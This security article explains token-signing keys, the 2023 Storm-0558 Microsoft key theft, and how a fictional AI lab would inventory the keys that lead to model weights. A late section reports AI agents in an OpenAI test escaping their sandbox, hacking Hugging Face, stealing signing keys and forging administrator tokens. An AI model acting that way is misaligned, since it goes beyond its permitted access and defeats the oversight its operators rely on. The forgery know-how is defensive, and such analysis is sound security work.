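# Custody and rotation of identity token-signing keys

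## Token-signing keys and what a stolen one allows

Single sign-on lets one system, the identity provider, log users in on behalf of many others, called relying parties. After a successful login, the identity provider issues a token, which is a statement of who the user is, signed with a private token-signing key. Relying parties admit the user based on this signed token and never receive a password, so anyone who obtains the key, or finds a way to use it, can impersonate any user those systems admit. At a company that trains frontier AI models, those systems can include the storage that holds model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Custody of the key refers to where it is kept and who can use it. Rotation means replacing it with a new one, on schedule or in an emergency.

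### From the login to the access decision

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the login process into six steps. Suppose an employee, Ana, wants to see her payslip. She opens the payroll application, which finds no session for her and sends her browser to the identity provider. The identity provider looks up payroll's login requirements and asks Ana for a password, a second factor and perhaps proof that her laptop belongs to the company. Once Ana passes these checks, the identity provider signs a token and gives it to her browser, which sends it to payroll. Payroll verifies the token, applies its own access rules and lets her in.

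When she opens the expenses system ten minutes later, the identity provider can issue a second token without asking for her password again, which is why people like the arrangement. Software uses it too. A service account can present an access token to a cloud interface without human involvement.

### What a token contains

A common format is the JSON Web Token, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specified for the internet's main standards body. A signed token has three parts with full stops between them. The encoding turns each part into characters that are safe in a web address, but it hides nothing, and anyone who holds the token can decode it. Here is an invented one, decoded:

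```
header      { "typ": "JWT", "alg": "ES256", "kid": "2026-09-a" }

claims      { "iss": "login.example",
              "sub": "u-48213",
              "aud": "payroll.example",
              "iat": 1791363600,
              "exp": 1791367200,
              "jti": "7f0c2e91",
              "auth_time": 1791363480,
              "acr": "aal2" }

signature   Tf3k9cXw...Wq0A   (86 characters in full)
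```

The header holds what a relying party needs to check the signature. "typ" marks the object as a JSON Web Token, "alg" gives the signature algorithm and "kid" identifies the key. A relying party should keep its own list of acceptable algorithms, because the format also allows an "alg" value of "none" for a token with no signature.

The claims are the statement itself. "iss" is the issuer, the identity provider. "sub" is the subject, here Ana's account number. "aud" is the audience, the relying party the token is meant for, and any relying party not named there must reject the token. Times are given in seconds since the start of 1970. The identity provider issued this token ("iat") at 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, and it expires ("exp") an hour later. "jti" is a unique identifier that lets a relying party refuse a token it has already seen. The last two fields come from OpenID Connect,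 a login protocol that uses this format. "auth_time" is when Ana logged in, two minutes before the token was issued, and "acr" is how strong that login was. "aal2" is the middle of NIST's three levels of login strength and requires two factors.

Jones and colleagues made every claim they defined optional and left each application to decide which to require, so an application can accept a token with no audience and still conform to the basic format. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the NIST rules for federal agencies, is much stricter. It requires an issuer, audience, issue time, validity window, identifier, login time and signature.

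### Signatures and published keys

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The identity provider uses the private key to compute a signature over the exact bytes of the header and claims, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches those bytes. If one digit of Ana's account number changes, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one isn't feasible, so the provider can give the public key to everyone. A successful check proves only that someone who could use the private key signed those bytes, not that a login came first.

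Some systems use a single shared secret for both signing and checking tokens. Any relying party that can check such a token can also forge one, at least one that it would itself accept. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend against this approach, but acknowledge that if each pair of identity provider and relying party has its own secret, the compromise of one secret does not affect the other pairs.

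Under OpenID Connect, the identity provider publishes a key set (JWKS), a list of its current public keys and their identifiers, so that relying parties can find the key they need. A relying party often stores only the address of that list and fetches the keys when it needs them. For the basic check, it reads the key identifier ("kid") in the token, finds the matching key in the issuer's key set, tests the signature, and compares the issuer, audience and expiry with what it expects. The identifiers are useful when an identity provider changes keys, because the list holds both the old key and the new one for a while.

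SAML, an older standard that many workplace web applications still use, does the same job in a different format. Its tokens are XML documents called assertions. A metadata file describes the identity provider and includes a certificate containing its public key. Administrators often say "signing certificate" when they mean the certificate and its private key together, which can confuse newcomers because the certificate alone is public and can't be used to sign anything.

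Published keys must be protected from tampering, even though they aren't secret. An attacker who can add their own public key to the key set doesn't need to steal the identity provider's private key, because relying parties will fetch the added key and accept any token it verifies. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore want identity providers to serve key sets over encrypted, authenticated connections and, where feasible, to sign them.

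### Why the login does not stop a forgery

The identity provider checks Ana's password, second factor and laptop before it issues a token. A forger who has the signing key can skip those checks. The forger writes a set of claims with Ana's account number as the subject, payroll as the audience, the current time, and an "acr" value that records a two-factor login. The forger then signs the claims and presents the token to payroll, which finds the signature valid.

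Payroll has no way to detect that the login checks were skipped. As Temoshok and colleagues explain, a relying party takes no part in the login, so it depends on the identity provider to report the login's strength. People accurately describe such attacks as bypassing multi-factor authentication, since the forger is never asked for a second factor and does not have to defeat it. The attackers in the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, forged SAML assertions in this way, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount. Giving Ana a new password or security key does not stop the forger, whose token depends on neither.

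A check on something the forger cannot write into the token can still stop a forgery. Payroll, or a gateway in front of it, can admit only registered devices or network addresses, and can look for odd locations or impossible travel. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise that no system should base its decision on a token's validity alone, and they claim that registration ensures forged tokens work only from registered devices or network endpoints. That seems right if the relying party checks its own register, but not if it reads the device's status from a claim in the token, which the forger can also write.

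Back-channel presentation is another obstacle to using a stolen key. The browser carries only a short reference, which the relying party uses to collect the token directly from the identity provider. A forger has no valid reference. The protection works only if the relying party rejects tokens that arrive any other way.

The most demanding check is a second authenticator that the relying party verifies itself. Temoshok and colleagues require this at their highest level of federation assurance, partly to defend against a compromised identity provider. In one version, the relying party keeps the public key of Ana's security key in its own account record, which no signature from the identity provider can change. In the other, the token identifies the authenticator. This looks weaker against a stolen signing key, since a forger could name their own authenticator, so the relying party must confirm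 by independent means that the named authenticator belongs to Ana's account. In both versions, the relying party has to insist on the highest level, or a forger can avoid the check by claiming a lower one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few organisations to accept the inconvenience for ordinary use, but they keep the option for high-risk resources where the relying party fears forgery.

Everything above about forged tokens assumes stateless checking, in which the relying party checks only the signed token. In stateful checking, the relying party looks up each session on the identity provider's server. This makes it easy to end a session, but it has historically worked poorly in large, decentralised systems and seldom works between organisations.

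### Stealing one token and stealing the key

Thieves also steal genuine tokens, for instance from a browser. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them. The relying party can't tell a stolen token from a forged one when it is presented, but stealing the signing key gives a thief much wider access. Someone who steals Ana's payroll token can use payroll as Ana until the token expires, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a lifetime of no more than an hour. The identity provider also has a record of issuing that token. A thief with the signing key can keep making new tokens, choosing the user, audience and expiry time for each, and the chosen user can be an administrator.

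Defences against stolen tokens and session cookies do not always work against a stolen signing key. A list of revoked tokens catches only tokens that the identity provider knows about. Device-bound session credentials, a new technique, tie a browser session to a key in the user's own machine, so a stolen session cookie is useless elsewhere. But a forger who opens a new session with a forged token would get a session bound to the forger's machine. Short token lifetimes help less than they appear to against either kind of theft, because the session that a relying party opens usually far outlives the token that started it, as Temoshok and colleagues point out. A forged token may therefore need to work only once.

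### Four ways a signing key fails

An attacker can copy the key. In the SolarWinds campaign, the attackers took over administrator accounts with privileged access to Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft's identity provider software for an organisation's own servers, and accessed the signing certificates there. Someone with a copy of the key can forge tokens on their own computer, where the identity provider cannot detect it. They can still do this after being removed from the network, so the remedy is for every relying party to stop accepting the key.

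Instead of copying the key, an attacker can get the system that holds it to sign tokens of the attacker's choosing. A hardware security module, a device that keeps the key inside itself, prevents copying but may still sign for an intruder who controls a server authorized to request signatures. The harm can continue after defenders regain that server, because the intruder chooses the times in each token, and the format has a field ("nbf") for a token that becomes valid only later. Unless something limits what the device will sign, an intruder with an afternoon's access could produce a year's supply of one-hour tokens, which would keep working, each in its own hour, until relying parties stop trusting the key.

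In the third failure, the relying party accepts a valid signature from a key that it should not trust for that token. This happened in 2023, when thieves used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email. Jones and colleagues had warned in general terms that the signing key must verifiably be under the control of the party that the token names as its issuer. Checking the signature shows only that a particular key produced it, so the relying party must also know whose key it is and what the owner may use it for.

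Lastly, relying parties can go on trusting an old key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say an organisation that retires a key should remove it from the published metadata and then destroy every copy of the private half, including those in backups and archives. But the identity provider may leave the key in its metadata, or a relying party may keep using a saved copy of the metadata, or a SAML certificate that somebody installed by hand years ago, without checking for changes. In that case, a private key stolen from a forgotten backup tape is as useful to a thief as one stolen from the live server.

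### The other kind of identity root

Token-signing keys are one kind of identity root, a key whose holder can create identities that other systems accept. The other kind is the key of a certificate authority, a system that signs certificates binding a name to a public key. Many organisations run their own certificate authority and let staff log in with the certificates it issues. An attacker who has that authority's key can make a certificate in Ana's name, known as a golden certificate. If the identity provider accepts certificates at login, it will accept this one as valid and issue a genuine token, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one. If a relying party's second check depends on certificates from the same authority, the attacker can pass that check too.

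## How a stolen Microsoft key opened government mailboxes in 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft believes the group conducts espionage from China. It first called the group Storm-0558 and renamed it Antique Typhoon in 2024. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of federal officials and private-sector security experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the State Department. Most of its information about Microsoft's internal systems comes from Microsoft's briefings, so little of it is independently confirmed.

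### A key that outlived its retirement date

Microsoft runs two identity providers. The older one, which it designed more than 20 years ago, logs people in to personal accounts such as Outlook.com. The newer one, Entra (formerly Azure Active Directory), serves companies and government departments. Each has its own signing keys, and Microsoft never meant a key from one to work for accounts in the other.

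The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's consumer identity provider. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed after running into trouble hardening the systems that held consumer keys. In *Compromised Microsoft Key*, the cloud security company Wiz matched the key to a certificate valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021.

By 2023, the enterprise provider rotated its keys automatically. Microsoft planned the same automation for the consumer provider but hadn't introduced it. Staff there rotated keys by hand, infrequently, until a major cloud outage in 2021, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to manual rotation. Microsoft then stopped rotating consumer keys altogether, and the responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of the active keys. Pausing rotation after the outage was understandable as a stopgap until the automation was ready, but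 two years later Microsoft still hadn't resumed it.

According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the 2016 key was already inactive when the group used it, which means Microsoft no longer signed tokens with it. Yet Wiz found the public half still on Microsoft's published key lists on 27 June 2023, more than two years after the certificate expired. Microsoft's mail systems evidently didn't enforce that expiry date, or they would have rejected the forged tokens.

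### Why work mailboxes accepted a consumer key

A stolen consumer key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. But customers wanted applications that could log in both personal and work accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both account types at one address. An application that fetches keys from there must therefore also check that the signing key belongs to the issuer named in the token.

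Microsoft documented the issuer check but did not add it to the code library it offered developers for testing signatures. When the mail system switched to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks and did not add their own, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). From then on, anyone with the 2016 consumer key could sign a token that named the enterprise provider as issuer and a State Department official as subject. The mail system would find the key on the shared list, verify the signature, and open the mailbox.

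The hackers logged in to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email, with a forged token. They then used one of its interfaces to get a token for Exchange Online, the mail service behind it. A design flaw let them keep their access by presenting a token they had already received to get a new one. Their scripts downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations. Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered that a consumer key worked on enterprise mail, but guesses that it did so by trial and error.

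### What the group took

The earliest access that Microsoft found was on 15 May 2023, but there may have been earlier access, because Microsoft was relying on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days. Its first announcement (Microsoft, 2023) reported about 25 affected organisations. The final count was 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon and Daniel Kritenbrink, the senior State Department official for East Asia.

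The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A Senate staffer who attended a State briefing told CNN that the group had broken into ten accounts, nine of them belonging to people who worked on East Asia and the Pacific, according to India Today NE's *Chinese hackers breached Microsoft, stole more than 60,000 US state department emails*, but the figures in the Board's timeline add up to 13 accounts.

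The group took little, even though the key could open practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft thinks the group held back to reduce the risk of detection. The hackers may have been after information about Secretary of State Antony Blinken's upcoming visit to Beijing, which several of the State Department victims were helping to prepare.

### How the State Department caught it

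The State Department's own security staff were the first to notice the intrusion. They saw odd activity in the mail system on 15 June, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule analyses MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to Exchange Online mailboxes and the application responsible. The department's analysts had worked out which applications normally accessed its mailboxes and how they behaved, and they set the rule to flag departures from that pattern. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal. The analysts rated the alert as moderate but investigated it anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day.

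The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian agencies, later reproduced as much of the email theft as it could without the signing key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log, because even with a forged token they had to open the mail to steal it.

Hardly any other victim could have written such a rule, because Microsoft supplied the log only with premium licences like State's, and few if any of the others had one. Even a licence was not enough by itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed such a large log in any detail, and it doubts that smaller ones could.

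Victims who got the log afterwards couldn't use it to see earlier activity. Microsoft switched on the better logging when it told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was a victim, but it had not collected that data for the preceding weeks. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, and audit logs later showed that the group had got in by 6 June. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity because British victims also lacked the log. Microsoft has since extended the logging to all users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government*.

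Microsoft's investigators first assumed, wrongly, that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on the victims' devices. On Microsoft's advice, the British centre spent two days gathering as many of those devices as it could, but this didn't help the investigation. Microsoft's analysts then compared the credentials in use on the mail system with the identity provider's logs and found no matching tokens. They suspected a stolen enterprise key, but by 26 June they had worked out that it was a consumer key. This made the search much easier, because Microsoft no longer signed anything with that key, so every token with its signature had to be a forgery. The group kept trying to use the key after Microsoft had revoked it, and those failed attempts helped identify the accounts it was targeting.

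The dates for the revocation are not quite consistent. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for the discovery that the group was using the key, but Wiz saw the public half still listed on 27 June. By 3 July, Microsoft had revoked the key, cleared related data from the caches of other systems, corrected its software libraries and replaced its other signing keys.

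Telling the victims went less well. The first message that Congressman Bacon noticed was an email asking him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent and changed the password without using the link, which was sensible but did not protect him against forged tokens.

### The theft itself

Nobody has established how the key left Microsoft. Storm-0558 had access to the company's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft had bought a networking firm, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and given one of its engineers corporate credentials without noticing that the group had already compromised the engineer's device. The group captured a token from the engineer, reused it to log in, and looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key, but believes it did, mainly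 because it is the only other time the group is known to have got in.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a detailed explanation of the theft. It said the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a copy of the process's memory. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the order of events, left it in. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where credential scanners missed the key. The group had compromised the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but it called this the most probable way the group got the key. Reporters repeated parts of this explanation as fact. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* was more cautious, praising Microsoft's openness but saying the explanation raised as many questions as it answered.

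Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Soon after publishing the post, it realised that its account was inaccurate. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers were judging their own risk on the belief that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

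In the correction, Microsoft withdrew most of its earlier account. It now said that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. It also withdrew the suggestion that moving dumps out was standard practice, and said only that its rules had not prohibited it. The remaining account is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened. The Board reports that Microsoft came to see the crash-dump theory as no more probable than others. Yet in the correction Microsoft kept a "leading hypothesis" that operational errors let key material out of the signing environment and that the group reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. These positions are consistent only if the key could have reached the debugging environment some other way, and Microsoft suggested none in the correction.

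Microsoft internally investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen. One was that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography, and another was that an insider had stolen the key while it was being created. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. After nine months, the teams were still investigating. Microsoft considers an insider unlikely and says it found no sign of a breach in the signing system.

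No later finding has settled the matter, and as of June 2026 Microsoft had added nothing to the March 2024 correction. The company's July 2023 analysis, last edited in June 2025, still includes a note that the investigation into the key's theft is complete.

The Cyber Safety Review Board considers losing a key far more serious when the owner doesn't know how it was taken, because the owner can't tell whether the same method would still work. The board also considers it unresolved whether the group took other keys. Microsoft says it has no indication that the group used any others. It responded as though others might have been stolen, revoking every consumer key that had been active and issuing new ones from the hardened key store that its enterprise systems used.

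### How much else the key could open

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it had seen the forged tokens used only against Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. Wiz determined much of what else they would have worked on by checking which of Microsoft's published key lists included the stolen key. It found the key on the lists for applications that accept personal accounts, either alone or together with work accounts. These include Microsoft's SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, as well as other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button.

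A forger could pose as any personal user of an application that accepted both personal and work accounts. The forger could pose as a work user only if the application's developers had left out the issuer check, as the mail system's developers had. Wiz feared that many had, because the check was Microsoft's own addition to the OpenID protocol and each developer had to implement it. An application for work accounts from many organisations was exposed only if its developers had pointed it to the shared list by mistake. Applications for a single organisation were safe, as were those using version 1.0 of Microsoft's login protocol. Wiz also warned that an application with a saved copy of the keys could keep accepting the stolen one after Microsoft revoked it, and that the group might have used its earlier access to set up another way in.

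In a statement to Channel Futures, Microsoft called the attacks Wiz described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and said it had not observed them in the wild. That is consistent with Wiz's claim, which was about what the key could do. But attacks on customers' own applications could often have gone unobserved, because Microsoft has no record of forged tokens being issued and most applications did not log which key had signed the tokens they accepted. Microsoft's statement is better supported for its own services, where it told the Board that it had analysed logs extensively and tracked the group directly. The Board agreed with Wiz that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft and third-party applications had it chosen to.

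### Which control would have made the difference

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and named several controls that would have stopped, limited or exposed it. Some of these claims hold regardless of how the key was stolen, but others depend on facts that nobody knows.

If Microsoft had retired the key on time and removed the public half from its lists, the key would have been useless by 2023. It is less clear whether this would have prevented the intrusion. If the group copied the key once in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, its copy would have been worthless, but if it had a way in that it could use again, it might have taken the next key. The Board also includes an alert for ageing keys among the controls that would have kept this key from being valid, which seems to overstate what an alert could do. Microsoft knew that the key was due for retirement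 in March 2021 and had put it off. An alert would have reminded people of that decision, but someone would still have had to reverse it.

The issuer check is a more reliable safeguard because it works no matter how or when the group got the key. With that check, the mail system would have rejected every work-account token signed with a consumer key, which would have protected the mail of State, Commerce and the other organisations. The group could still have read mail in personal accounts, including some that belonged to government officials.

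The forged tokens gave Microsoft two strong clues. They were signed with a key it no longer used, and the signatures on tokens for work accounts came from the consumer provider. Microsoft later described the wrong key as an obvious indicator, since none of its systems signed tokens that way. An automatic alert on either clue would probably have exposed the group early, without State's help and regardless of the victim's licence. The Board makes a similar but more cautious claim about alerts for tokens that don't match Microsoft's own way of generating them. Checking each token against a record of those issued could have blocked the forgeries on Microsoft's own services, though the Board notes that this isn't possible for third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

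It's much harder to say whether better storage would have prevented the theft. A hardware security module that never released the key would have kept it out of a crash dump, but might not have stopped an insider who was present when the key was created. Good records of access to the key wouldn't have prevented the theft, but they could have shown how and when it happened. The Board wants cloud providers to keep such records for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

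The Board recommends that cloud providers rotate keys automatically and often, store them in isolated systems, give customers separate keys, and bind tokens to a particular session or request. It also recommends that they check tokens against a record of those issued, use the same validation library everywhere, link related tokens in their logs, and add private data to genuine tokens so that forgeries stand out. Each practice was already in use at one or more major providers. Google recorded the tokens it issued in a database, and Amazon's cloud had customers sign each request instead of presenting a bearer token. The Board says that every practice would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion. That is doubtful for bound tokens, which stop a thief from reusing somebody else's token, because this group could make its own. But the Board also notes that some victims and responders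 spent a lot of time investigating token replay, which they could have ruled out at the start if the tokens had been bound.

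## Listing the keys that could open a path to model weights

Most of the keys that can lead to a lab's model weights are used mainly for something else, such as logging staff in to email, so the lab has to search for them. The most reliable way to find them is to start at the storage that holds the weights and work backwards. The lab lists the roles that can read that storage, the tokens or certificates that grant those roles, the issuers it trusts to sign them, the keys those issuers use, and the people and systems that can administer or back up each key.

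### Working backwards from the weight store

Larkfield, a fictional lab with nine signing keys, rents cloud storage for its weights. People and programs get access by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. Researchers have a role that lets them read weights for eight hours after a colleague approves the request. Training programs on the main computing cluster have one that lets them load and save weights. Storage administrators can't read the weights but can change who can, so their role also belongs on the list, even though a search for read permission alone would miss it.

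The store accepts only access tokens signed by the cloud provider's token service. Larkfield uses cloud federation, so its cloud account is set to trust certain outside issuers, and the token service exchanges a valid token from one of them for an access token. The trusted issuer for staff is the corporate identity provider. For training programs, it is the main cluster, which gives each program a signed token identifying it. Larkfield now has three keys on its list: the cloud provider's, the identity provider's and the cluster's.

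The list also has to include any key that an issuer relies on before signing. Larkfield's identity provider lets administrators log in with certificates from the lab's own certificate authority, so anyone with that authority's key could forge a certificate, known as a golden certificate, and use it to reach the weight store. That key is the fourth on the list. The search along each path ends at an issuer that doesn't rely on anyone else's signature.

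Larkfield should also compare each issuer's published keys with its own records, because an issuer may publish keys that people have forgotten, as Microsoft did with its stolen consumer key.

| Signing key | Signs for | Who holds it | Path to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud token service | Anyone with a cloud role | Cloud provider | Direct |
| Corporate identity provider | Staff | Identity vendor | Through the cloud token service |
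| Main cluster | Training programs | Platform team | Through the cloud token service |
| Certificate authority | Staff and laptops | IT team | Through the corporate identity provider |
| Build system | Jobs that build and test software | Build vendor | None found |
| Evaluation cluster | Programs that test models | Platform team | None found |
| Package repository | Users of internal software packages | Tools team | None found |
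| Customer login | Customers | Product team | None found |
| Test identity provider | Made-up accounts | IT team | None found |

The column for who holds each key needs more detail than a team name. Six platform engineers can log in to the servers that hold the main cluster's key. A nightly backup copies those servers to an archive that eleven other people can read. None of the eleven can request the researcher role, but any of them could copy the key from the archive and forge a training program's token. So seventeen people can obtain this key, and a list of people with access to the weights would leave out most of them.

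### A trust setting left over from a test

Larkfield drew up its table from architecture diagrams and interviews. When an engineer checks it against the trust settings in the cloud account, she finds that the role for training programs accepts tokens from the build system as well as the main cluster. A colleague had added the build system as a trusted issuer two years earlier so that a nightly test could load a small model from the weight store. The team dropped the test after four months but never removed the setting. The build system's key, which an outside vendor holds, is therefore the fifth on the list.

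The setting also accepts a token from any build job, not just the old test. All 240 of Larkfield's engineers can start build jobs, so any of them could, without stealing a key, get a genuine token that leads to the weights. An inventory should therefore record who can get an issuer to sign as well as who can copy its key.

Deleting the setting closes this path, but someone could open another later. Larkfield can export the settings regularly and compare each export with the last. Finding such a path early matters because Galluzzo and Regenscheid tie the protection a key needs to the sensitivity of the systems involved, and Larkfield chose its build vendor on the assumption that the key protected only software tests.

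A lab with several copies of its weights must repeat the search for each copy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If each cloud holds a copy of the weights, each copy has its own roles and trusted issuers.

### What labs have said about their identity systems

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is unusually specific, though it is now more than two years old. OpenAI said that its research environment used Microsoft's Entra for identity, the enterprise provider that hackers impersonated in 2023 to read government mail. Its programs ran on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing clusters, which can issue its own tokens. A service called AccessManager handled access requests. Reading storage that contained weights required approval from more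 than one person, and the permission expired after a set time. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles, and people checked its suggestions.

Requiring approval from several people is a good defence against one compromised account. It is weaker against a stolen signing key if the approvers log in through the same identity provider, because a forger could pose as the researcher and then as the approvers. OpenAI's post does not specify how approvers prove who they are.

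Anthropic has favoured giving nobody permanent access to critical systems since it published *Frontier Model Security* in 2023. By May 2025, when it reported on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards for its more capable models, employees who needed access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also used single sign-on. A forged token would let an attacker skip the security key check if the access system relies on single sign-on to perform it, but not if the system checks the key itself. Anthropic's description fits either design.

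According to the February 2026 report, Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen password or token but not of a signing key. Only approved devices can log in to systems containing weights. Whether this stops a forger depends, again, on which system does the checking. The most useful control against forgery is probably a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources when they come from outside approved network locations. Anthropic designed it to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines, and it should work equally well against forged tokens, but it won't stop someone who is already inside the network.

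OpenAI's staff also use physical security keys, according to SecurityBrief US, which describes them as protection against phishing. They don't stop forged tokens.

Later statements are less specific about identity. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it hardened its training infrastructure with isolation, network controls and more monitoring, but the post doesn't cover signing keys. In its safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to broadly harden its internal systems against weight theft and other attacks by July 2027. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers. It says Anthropic now signs all its internal "token traffic", but those tokens are pieces of text that its models produce, not login credentials.

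None of these descriptions identifies which signing keys could give access to the weights or who holds those keys. Keeping a full list secret is reasonable, since a thief could also use it, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a lab has made one.

### Who might take or use the keys

Spies carried out both of the big token forgeries described so far, the SolarWinds campaign and the 2023 theft of government email. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that target the company specifically. A group like Storm-0558 would therefore fall outside the standard if it chose Anthropic as a target. The February 2026 report says that defence against the most capable state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

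The standard also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. The people who run identity systems may not have this access. One of Larkfield's eleven archive readers would count as a basic insider, which the standard does cover, even though that person could impersonate any training program. A lab that sorts its staff by weight access alone may supervise researchers most closely and pay much less attention to the people who can reach its signing keys.

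The inventory includes suppliers that hold keys, such as Larkfield's cloud provider, identity vendor and build vendor, and suppliers whose software runs close to the keys. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, got into their victims' networks through malware in a supplier's product before they forged any tokens. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs and approval of access. Its published summary of these requirements does not mention custody of signing keys, so a lab should ask about that separately.

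### Agents that forged administrator tokens

The list of what might take a key should now include AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when agents running them got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to solve the test's tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions.

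The agents started with passwords and tokens that people had left exposed on the internet, then took more from Hugging Face's own systems. They also took signing material from Hugging Face, which one agent used to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. Inside OpenAI, agents took the signing key for the package repository that supplied them with software and used it to forge an administrator token, which the repository accepted.

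That was on 13 July. Six days later, agents running a different OpenAI model found a copy of the repository's key that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to forge a new administrator token. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but this would not have stopped anyone who still had the key. OpenAI later removed the repository from that research environment.

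On the day of the second forgery, agents also gained administrator control of a cloud cluster and access to tokens for the systems that managed OpenAI's secrets, cloud identities and software builds. OpenAI's account does not make clear how much of this access came from the forged token and how much from other flaws the agents exploited. An alert about unusual identity-related activity led OpenAI to investigate.

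Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The second use of the key falls outside that period, so the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the investigation's main findings.

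OpenAI ran these models without the safeguards it uses in its products, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that it never intended to release. So the incident isn't good evidence of how often a released model would do the same. But a lab's internal models are the ones closest to its weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. In a milder example, Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had very occasionally used login credentials in ways the user did not intend.

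Human thieves usually have some idea of what they are after, but an agent may take a key because it is stuck on an unrelated task. If it leaves a copy where other agents can read it, they can use the key too. Anthropic's roadmap now describes monitoring insiders "both human and AI", and the inventory should also treat agents as insiders. For each key, Larkfield needs to list the agents that can reach the system holding it, and what those agents could get that system to sign.

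The incident also shows that Larkfield's table misses a path from the package repository to the weights. The lab found none because the weight store doesn't accept the repository's tokens. But a repository administrator can replace a software package, and if the main cluster installs the replacement, it will run with a training program's access to the weights. OpenAI's agents similarly replaced a trusted piece of test software with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. Larkfield therefore has to check where the main cluster's software comes from as well as who can log in to the store. The package repository's key becomes the sixth on the list. The build system's key stays on the list even after Larkfield deletes the old trust setting, because build jobs make the packages that the cluster installs.

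## Choosing who holds the key: the identity provider or the customer

An outside vendor holds the key that signs tokens for Larkfield's staff. The lab could run its own identity provider and hold the key itself. Some hosted services also let the customer upload a signing key, which the vendor then uses.

| | Vendor holds the key | Customer runs the identity provider | Customer uploads a key to the vendor |
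|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it | Vendor, unless hardware prevents it | Customer, unless hardware prevents it | Both |
| Who can sign with it | Vendor | Customer | Both |
| Who rotates it | Vendor, sometimes when the customer asks | Customer | Customer |
| Who sees its logs | Vendor, which decides what to pass on | Customer | Vendor for its own signing, customer for any other copy |
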